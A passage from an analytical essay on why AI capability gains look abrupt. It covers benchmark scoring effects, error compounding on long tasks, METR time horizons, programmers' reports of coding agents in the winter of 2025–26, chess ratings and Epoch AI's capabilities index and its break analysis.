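| Claude Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra | 32.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 | 18.5 | 2.6 |

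Astra made the biggest leap in percentage points, which ARC Prize calls a "noticeable step-function change", but both previous increases were larger when measured in odds. The largest was the rise from 1.5% to 7.8%, even though the best model still failed at most of the test afterward. At the time, Alberto called 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and said models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the line on the chart continued. They came close on the standard harness and saturated it with memory features.

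The progress is still large after the conversion. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the odds rose almost 400-fold in about five months. The S-shape explains why most people noticed the progress in July and September, but not why the models improved so quickly.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula accounts for some of that speed. A level's score is the ratio of the actions a human needs to the actions the model needs, squared and capped at 100%. Suppose a person needs 10 actions and successive models need 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 on average. Each halving quadruples the score, from 1% to 4%, 16% and 64%. The next model, with 6.25 actions, gets 100%, as would any model that needed 10 or fewer. With the memory features, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which earns no extra credit.

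Sources describe the human baseline differently. The Decoder describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's September post gives the median player among those who completed the level. Switching to a slower human standard would raise every model's score. If the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, scores could rise up to fourfold, much less than the rise in the table.

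How sudden the rise looks also depends on how much a test's items vary in difficulty. If all the items are equally hard and the odds of a correct answer triple every year, the score takes four years to go from 10% to 90%. If the items' difficulty is spread evenly over a range that takes ten years to cross at that rate, the same rise takes almost nine years. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that people can do but current models cannot, which bunches the tasks just above the models' level, so a flat start is partly a result of the design. Combining easy and hard benchmarks into one index avoids much of this problem.

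Training can also produce a real but narrow leap. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC Prize had published the format of ARC-AGI-3, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder cites Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 only tied with two other models and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These results don't show what Anthropic trained on, but they are a reason not to assume that a jump on one benchmark means an equal jump in general ability.

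### Marking that hides partial progress

A FrontierMath problem earns full credit for the right final answer and nothing for a nearly right one. On a hypothetical test with ten-digit answers, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole number right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Even if accuracy per digit improves steadily from 50% to 99%, the share of correct answers stays near zero until the model is already good at digits.

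The harder successor to Tier 4 has the same property. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 open mathematical conjectures, each of which a model must prove or disprove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Astra solved two, or 3%, so the same model scores near the maximum on one mathematics benchmark and near zero on another. The score doesn't distinguish a model that has most of a proof from one that has made no progress, so a future record on the Erdős problems may again look like a sudden leap.

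Repeated attempts can reveal some of the missing information. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. The model therefore had some chance of solving problems that it missed in a single run. Estimating that chance for each problem would give earlier warning than waiting for the score to rise, but it costs more and gives no information about problems that no model ever solves.

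### Tasks with many steps

A more precise marking scheme does not help if the work is only useful once every step is right. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability p, errors are independent, and it never repairs one. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with an even chance is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A rise from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks twice as long.

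How length grows over time depends on how the error rate falls. The next table compares three paths from an error rate of 4%: the rate halves every year, falls by one percentage point every year, or approaches a floor of 1%, with the distance to the floor halving every year.

| Year | Error halves | Steps | Error falls by 1 point | Steps | Error approaches 1% | Steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
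| 0 | 4% | 17 | 4% | 17 | 4% | 17 |
| 1 | 2% | 34 | 3% | 23 | 2.5% | 27 |
| 2 | 1% | 69 | 2% | 34 | 1.75% | 39 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 138 | 1% | 69 | 1.38% | 50 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 277 | 0% | no limit | 1.19% | 58 |

Length grows exponentially only on the first path, where the error rate falls by a constant factor. If the error rate instead falls by the same number of percentage points each time, scores on a test of single steps rise linearly, but length grows superexponentially, close to the hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. That growth can't last, because no real system gets to zero errors. With an error floor, length levels off at 69 steps.

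On the first path, the score on a test of 100-step tasks would jump from 2% in year 0 to 13% in year 1, 37% in year 2, 61% in year 3 and 78% in year 4, while accuracy per step would rise only from 96% to 99.75%.

### Sinha's running sums

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow even when the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially. They then tested whether its assumptions hold. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common English words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

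Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect record after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Its error rate must have risen along the way, which contradicts the simple formula's assumption of a constant rate.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this. But models trained to reason before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

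The researchers also measured how many additions each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step had the same, independent chance of error, GPT-5's per-step accuracy would be about 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 99.81%. GPT-5 could do 18 times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though a test of single additions would need thousands of questions to tell them apart.

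Without written reasoning, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six additions in one turn, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 could do over 100. The jump came from a new training method that changed what the models could do, not from how the test is scored, because the score is a plain count of steps with no ceiling. However, running sums are far simpler than paid work, where a model can often notice a mistake and go back. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

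### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to METR's data. He proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each model would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. If the failure rate halved every seven months, the time horizon at any success rate would double in the same period.

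If the failure rate were constant, as the model assumes, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR's figures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it between a sixth and a quarter. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's February estimates of the two horizons differ by a factor of 14. The newest models therefore fail short tasks far more often than a constant failure rate would imply.

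In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted the more flexible curve

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where t is the length of the task, s sets the scale, and k shows how the failure rate changes. At k = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people at about 0.37.

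The 99% horizon depends heavily on k. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes if the failure rate were constant (k = 1), but 37 seconds if k were 0.6. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the k = 0.6 curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show what happens within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose that at each task length, half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The model succeeds on 73% of the one-hour tasks, and a constant failure rate would predict 28% at four hours and 0.6% at 16 hours. The model instead succeeds on 45% and 25%, because its successes on long tasks come almost entirely from those with the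 16-hour half-life. The failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant in every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao's test uses repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If double successes at the shorter task are more common than single successes at the longer one, the failure rate rises as tasks get longer. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. Comparing runs started at different times pointed to a rising rate for all five frontier models on the older suite and three of five on TH1.1. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks that people had been timed on, no frontier model showed a clear rise.

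The test assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which the data can't confirm. A rising failure rate could mean that errors accumulate, as in Sinha's sums, or that difficulty grows faster than human time. If improvement halves the failure rate at every point in a task, the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 3.2 at k = 0.6, 2 at k = 1 and 1.4 at k = 2. Horizons therefore grow exponentially over the years for any fixed k if the halvings come at regular intervals, but the doubling time depends on k.

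### The dispute over emergent abilities

Several years earlier, researchers debated similar jumps in scores as models got larger, rather than over time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and then improved sharply. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

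In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo attributed these jumps to the metric. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under one of two scoring methods, either multiple choice or an exact match with the right answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth rise. They also created artificial jumps in image models by choosing a harsh metric.

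The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that the metric might explain the jump, and had shown that models' underlying predictions improved while their scores stayed at chance. Schaeffer's result shows that the ability was improving before the scores jumped, but the jump in exact answers still matters to anyone who needs a correct sum.

Later work found that smoother measures can predict some jumps. For its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI forecast the model's success rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that extra training on a task makes the jump occur in smaller models. They used this to forecast when models without that training would improve, in some cases for models trained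 with up to four times the computing power of those they had tested.

Other results show limits to Schaeffer's explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's general prediction error falls below a threshold, even when measured with smoother metrics. The same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model assigns to each wrong option as well as the right one.

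Most of these forecasts compare models that are built in a similar way and differ mainly in computing power. A forecast for a calendar date also has to anticipate changes of method, such as the move to reasoning models, and changes to the test. Before ARC-AGI-3 was released, its designers expected models to keep needing more actions than people even once they could solve the games. Six months later, Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels.

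## Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Around the end of 2025, many programmers reported that coding agents had become useful within a few weeks. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, use a language model to read existing code, edit it, run it and try to fix whatever fails. The programmers were describing how they worked rather than benchmark scores, so a benchmark's ceiling or harsh marking scheme cannot explain the jump.

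### What programmers said, and when

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, publicly changed his mind about AI agents in late 2025. In October he was calling them useless, according to The Decoder. In late December he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he said he thought he could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the tools of roughly the past year, and blamed his own lack of skill for not having done so.

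In January Andrej Karpathy wrote that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. According to notes on that post in erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*, he did 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and 20% with agents in November, and the shares flipped in December. In late February he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His example, as The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports, was a video dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

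Karpathy's account became more dramatic between December and February. In December he wrote about a year of new tools that he had failed to master, and in February he wrote about better models and a change that took one month. If agents did a fifth of his coding in November, they already worked to some extent before December. Still, going from a fifth to four-fifths in a month is a large change, and it describes his work rather than his feelings about it.

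Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, spent the weekend before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 using a preview of it to rework one of his software packages. When the preview expired on Sunday evening, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) concluded that his work had not revealed a meaningful difference between the two models.

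On 4 January, Willison (2026) called Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an "inflection point", meaning a turning point, not the middle of an S-curve. He thought small improvements had moved the models across "an invisible capability line". He dated both models to November, although GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. In May, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) wrote that agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work" and that this had taken a little while to become clear.

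Other programmers give different dates and causes. Ronacher (2025) says in *A Year Of Vibes* that he was using Claude Code almost hands-off in June. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, describes one improvement in the summer and another in December and January. Agents' help rose from about 20% of the author's coding effort in August to about 60%. Lawson (2026) says in *AI tribalism* that he thought of language models as amusing toys a year earlier but now leaves about 90% of his code to Claude Code. He is sure he saw a threshold, but not whether it was due to Opus 4.5, the training method or the design of Claude Code.

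Willison collects more accounts of this kind in *november-2025-inflection*. The writer Paul Ford says Claude Code suddenly got much better in November. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had checked on AI now and then for two years and thought it was garbage until he tried it again around January. Max Woolf, another former sceptic, calls Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than coding models from just months before. Willison selected these posts because they fit his idea of a turning point, and people whose work had not changed had less reason to write about it. The posts are good evidence that some experienced programmers changed their habits that winter, but we can't tell from them how many did.

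### What METR measured over the same months

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The table shows how much METR's 50% time horizon grew from each model to the next.

| Step | Days | 50% horizon, minutes | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 109 | 214 to 320 | 1.5-fold | 188 days |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 | 320 to 719 | 2.2-fold | 63 days |
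| Whole period | 182 | 214 to 719 | 3.4-fold | 104 days |

At face value, the speed-up came too late to explain the programmers' experience. Time horizons grew slowly up to Opus 4.5, the model many of them credit, and quickly only with Opus 4.6, which came out after Karpathy and Lawson had changed how they worked. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days for models since 2024. At that rate from GPT-5 onwards, Opus 4.5 would have reached 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5.2 did not make a large jump either. Lee puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at twice that of GPT-5.2, which implies about six hours for GPT-5.2.

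The estimates are too imprecise to establish even this much. METR's usual interval runs from half the estimate to double it, which puts GPT-5's horizon between 1 hour 47 minutes and 7 hours 8 minutes, and Opus 4.5's between 2 hours 40 minutes and 10 hours 40 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. A horizon of six hours would fit all three models. This overlap exaggerates the doubt about whether the models improved, because they attempted mostly the same tasks and their estimates share many errors, but it shows how little one can conclude from a single step between models.

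An error in the middle value, for Opus 4.5, also makes growth look too fast in one step and too slow in the other. If that model's true horizon was 7 hours 22 minutes, only 38% above the estimate, the doubling time was a constant 104 days. Growth over the whole period also fits the earlier trend. With the uncorrected 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is more comparable with the other two figures, the doubling time from August to February is 90 days, close to the 89 days METR had published a week before Opus 4.6 came out.

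METR's data therefore show no break in the winter, though they could not have revealed a small one. A one-off doubling, equal to about three months of progress, could easily fall within the margin of error for a single model. A tenfold jump would be harder to miss, since on METR's older suite it would have raised the horizon from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to almost 23 hours, above the top of the interval for Opus 4.5. If Woolf's "order of magnitude" refers to the length of tasks, METR's results don't support it.

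A year later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered a similar question about Anthropic's models in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single step change, at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but he rejects that reading once he includes models Anthropic had not released. Programmers outside the company could not have been reacting to those unreleased models.

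### How a steady gain can change habits abruptly

A programmer who hands a task to an agent has to write instructions and check the result, and then do the work by hand if the agent has failed. Let w be the time the task takes by hand, c the time for instructing and checking, and p the agent's chance of success. The expected time with the agent is

c + (1 − p) × w

This is less than w only if p is greater than c/w. Below that level the agent wastes time on average, even if it often succeeds.

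Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its work take 72 minutes. The agent is worth using only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. The next table assumes that the agent's 50% horizon doubles every three months and that its success rate falls with task length as Opus 4.6's does.

| Month | 50% horizon | Success on a two-hour task | Expected time with the agent | Time saved |
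|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 hour | 41% | 143 min | −23 min |
| 3 | 2 hours | 50% | 132 min | −12 min |
| 6 | 4 hours | 59% | 121 min | −1 min |
| 9 | 8 hours | 68% | 111 min | 9 min |
| 12 | 16 hours | 75% | 102 min | 18 min |

The agent's success rate rises by about nine percentage points a quarter, and slightly less in the last one. But a programmer who always picks the faster method goes from giving the agent none of these tasks in month 6 to giving it all of them in month 9. This could also explain why Willison saw no difference over one weekend but saw a turning point six weeks later. An agent with a 59% success rate would complete about 12 of 20 such tasks, and one with a 68% rate would complete about 14, a difference that is hard to notice while working.

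Checking time can change too. Lawson runs a second AI tool over the code to find bugs and passes its findings back to Claude. Steve Newman, who had stopped programming in early 2023, writes in Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* that he can now be productive without looking at the code. He has the impression that this was not possible before Opus 4.5, and concludes that threshold effects make AI's impact hard to predict. Skipping the check greatly lowers c, but the formula assumes that the programmer catches every failure, so it leaves out the harm from bugs that nobody finds.

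The threshold explains why one person might switch suddenly, but not why many people switched in the same few weeks. In the example, a programmer who needs 54 minutes instead of 72 for instructing and checking should switch about five months earlier. Differences like that would spread adoption over many months, as the gap between Ronacher's switch in June and Karpathy's in December suggests. But a new model reaches everyone on the same day. The holidays probably helped too. Fowler (2026) points out in *November Inflection* that Christmas gave people with busy jobs two weeks to try the new models. Someone like Ashworth, who tests agents only occasionally, also sees several quarters of improvement at once.

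Programmers could have seen the change coming by keeping records. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison repeated a tip from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI: save the tasks that models fail at and try them again on each new model. Willison admitted he had let his own collection lapse. In the example, a programmer who tracked success rates and checking times would have seen the success rate rise from 41% to 50% to 59%, close to the required 60%, and could have expected the switch a few months ahead.

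METR has since tried to measure a similar break-even point in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement for the same cost; below it, the agent is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by roughly 1% and 1.5%. The highest horizon was about $3,300, so even models released well after the winter were worth using on this problem only with a small budget. An agent can therefore pass the threshold in everyday programming long before it does in harder work.

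### Chess ratings and results against grandmasters

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, uses computer chess to show how steady progress can feel sudden. In his essay *Horses* (2025), he writes that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000, and that the same grandmaster would lose 90% ten years later. Elo is a rating system in which a player's expected score depends only on the rating lead d over the opponent:

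expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A draw counts as half a win. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so when points rise steadily, the score follows an S-curve, as it does on a benchmark.

*Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), also gives a rate of 50 points a year. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list starts at 1,631 points in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and CITP puts the program Stockfish at around 3,400 in early 2018, which works out to 52 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one notable jump in that series, in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress.

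Jones's percentages don't follow from that rate. Programs must gain 763 points to cut a grandmaster's expected score from 90% to 10%, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years, the score would fall from 81% to 19%. His figure for 2000 is also too high. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as Stafford recalls in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Deep Blue was a supercomputer, but a line rising 50 points a year from 1984 puts ordinary programs at about 2,430 in 2000. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would have scored about 60% against them that year and about 8% in 2010. The Swedish ratings match human ones only roughly, but Jones is broadly right that the results reversed within about a decade while ratings rose at a fairly regular pace.

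Even so, a decade is much longer than a few weeks. The winter's change looked more abrupt because programmers were choosing between two ways of working, and a small difference between them can decide which one people choose. Chess programs did have a ceiling, which was perfect play. CITP cites an estimate that puts it at about 3,600 points, far above any human, so it did not keep grandmasters ahead.

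### Revenue as a sign of use

Payments to AI companies are evidence of use that doesn't rely on programmers' own reports. Claude Code had reached a revenue run rate of $1 billion by December 2025, according to *2025*, snowan's summary of Willison's review of the year. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so this is about $83 million a month. Many customers must have been paying before most people had time to experiment over Christmas. In 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was strongly rumoured to be close to its first profitable quarter, and he repeated stories of companies surprised by the size of their AI bills.

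Revenue is a poor measure of capability, partly because it depends on price. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per unit of text as the previous Opus, so customers had to use three times as much to produce the same revenue. An agent that works for an hour also processes far more text than an autocomplete tool, so revenue can rise sharply without new customers. Company rules also delay spending. In *Joy & Curiosity #105*, Ball describes programmers whose employers allow them only $50 of AI use a week, and who see little difference from agents as a result.

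A threshold can also make revenue jump when capability has grown steadily. In the worked example, spending on agents for two-hour tasks would go from nothing in month 6 to its full level in month 9, while the success rate rose by nine percentage points. We would therefore expect a sudden rise in Anthropic's revenue from either a leap in capability or a steady gain that made agents worth their cost.

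## Two trends that sped up: Epoch's index and the UK's cyber tests

A real change in the growth rate has to show up in measures of capability itself, not only in programmers' habits or companies' revenue. Besides METR, two organisations have reported such a change: Epoch AI, in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its tests of how well AI models can break into computer systems.

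### How the index puts models on one scale

Epoch AI built the index from nearly 40 benchmarks, partly to reveal changes in the pace of progress, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only a fifth of the possible combinations. To compare models that had never taken the same test, they assumed that

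score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

Suppose α is 1 on two benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 50% on the easy one and GPT-4.5 scores 88%, which puts GPT-4.5 two units higher. On the hard one, GPT-4.5 scores 12% and GPT-5 scores 50%, so GPT-5 is another two units up. It is therefore four units above GPT-4, although the two never took the same test. (These scores are invented.)

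Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales every other score to match. A model's score can change even when the model doesn't, because Epoch AI keeps adding results and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven new benchmarks in July. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 data and slightly behind it in the September 2026 data.

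Models also differ in ways that a single number doesn't capture. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They checked whether companies had tuned their models to the benchmarks the companies advertise. Models came out 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, or about two and a half months of progress, but that gap could easily be chance.

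### Why a straight line can mean exponential growth

Each extra unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, e^α. The ability scale that Nguyen and Fithian used for METR's tasks also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor per unit.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted this formula to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The correlation was strong, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). In the formula, the horizon doubles every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's scale. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives about five points for each doubling of the 80% horizon, and the table uses that figure.

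| Growth of the index per year | Doublings of the horizon per year | Doubling time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.3 points | 1.7 | 7.2 months |
| 14 points | 2.8 | 4.3 months |
| 15 points | 3 | 4 months |

Naam is only partly right that the index is designed to reflect exponential growth. Its formula makes equal steps on the index represent multiplication by equal factors. But the fit uses neither release dates nor task lengths, so the index's steady rise over time, in step with METR's horizons, is a finding about the models.

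*General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. It objects that modelling assumptions decide how far apart the index's points lie. If so, a bend in the index could come from the scale. Ho and colleagues tried a different formula, in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%, and it predicted benchmark scores about equally well. METR's horizons are a better reason to take a bend seriously, because they have a natural unit and also started to grow faster in 2024.

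### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date T:

index = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, fitted a, b and c for each, and kept the date with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The exact increase is 85%.

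To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI randomly resampled the models many times and repeated the fit each time. In 90% of these runs, the speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after the end of that range.

The break probably seems so early because the earlier method doesn't allow jumps, so its steeper line has to start climbing months before a jump to reach the right height. In its newest analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record-setting reasoning models and the record-setting models without reasoning, so the lines no longer have to meet. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, a jump worth about nine months of progress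 at the older rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024.

The growth before the break was also far from steady. These are the scores from the December 2025 data:

| Period | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLaM (December 2021) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 16.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.5 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 26.7 | 17 |

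The slope of 8.3 averages a fast period and an almost flat year. The early scores are imprecise (the interval for Google's GLaM runs from 89 to 116), but they suggest that part of the speed-up was a recovery from a pause.

GPT-4 also has a large effect on the newest figures, because the line for models without reasoning starts with it. Without GPT-4, the line through the other nine models in that group rises by about 11 points a year instead of 6, and reasoning models improved only 1.3 times as fast as that. *METR Time Horizons* similarly describes METR's 80% horizons as showing stagnation after GPT-4, a burst of rapid improvement, and then a return to the earlier slope.

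The speed-up may not extend to every skill. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found a speed-up on the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a speed-up there.

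### Why a search tends to find a break

A series with random scatter will seem to bend somewhere. Suppose a test for a break gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the date is chosen in advance. An analyst who tries ten unrelated dates and keeps the best has a 40% chance of a false alarm, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so these don't count as 5,000 independent tests, but trying them all still made a false alarm much more likely than testing a single date would have.

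Epoch AI did guard against this. It compared the two lines with a single line using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The two lines did better on both measures, and also did better in 90% of the redrawn datasets on AIC and about 80% on BIC. But both measures treat the break date as one ordinary parameter, which probably understates the flexibility gained by searching for the best date. Redrawing datasets from the same models doesn't help much either, because an accidental bend in the original data will usually reappear.

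Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. When the pace of progress doubled for all models, the method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. When the pace stayed the same, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If there is a 20% chance that progress has really sped up, and the method never misses a real change, an alarm raises that chance only to 40%. On the real data, the method found a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold for an alarm. Including models from before 2023 lowered the figure to 1.7.

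New data provide a much better test, because nobody could have used them to choose the break. The record on the index rose from 155.1 in December 2025, when Epoch AI's first analysis ended, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 15 points a year, almost exactly the faster slope. Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, but two earlier records had stood for longer, in the autumn of 2024 and the following winter. The faster pace has therefore lasted, though the pace before it is much less certain.

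### A step or a steeper slope in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview prompted a similar debate in the spring of 2026. There are three main explanations for a score far above the trend. It may be an outlier that later models don't repeat, progress may have jumped once, or the trend may have become steeper. The table gives an invented example in which the index had been rising by 15 points a year, and shows how far new models then score above the old trend.

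| Months after the change | Outlier | One-off step | Slope doubles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Nobody could tell the three apart after four months, but after eight months they differ by five points, more than the usual uncertainty of about three points either way for a recent frontier model.

The evidence from Mythos Preview was mixed. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had published no score for the model and that outside estimates put it on the existing trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, it appeared to make six months of progress in two. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may simply be larger than its predecessors, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. It adds that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal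 benchmarks.

Epoch AI's public scores show neither a large step nor a much steeper slope for the industry. All four models that set records between January and June 2026 scored within 1.6 points of the 14-point trend. If the slope had doubled in December 2025, the trend would have reached about 169 by the release of Fable 5, well above 165.8, the top of that model's interval. A 30% increase in the slope would have taken the trend to 164, below that limit, so a change of that size remains possible.

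The scores of Anthropic's public models look more like a staircase. Claude Opus 4.6 scored five points more than Opus 4.5, which had come out ten weeks earlier. The next two versions of Opus added less than three points in 16 weeks. Fable 5 then scored almost five points more than Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier. Opus 5, released in July, scored slightly lower than Fable 5.

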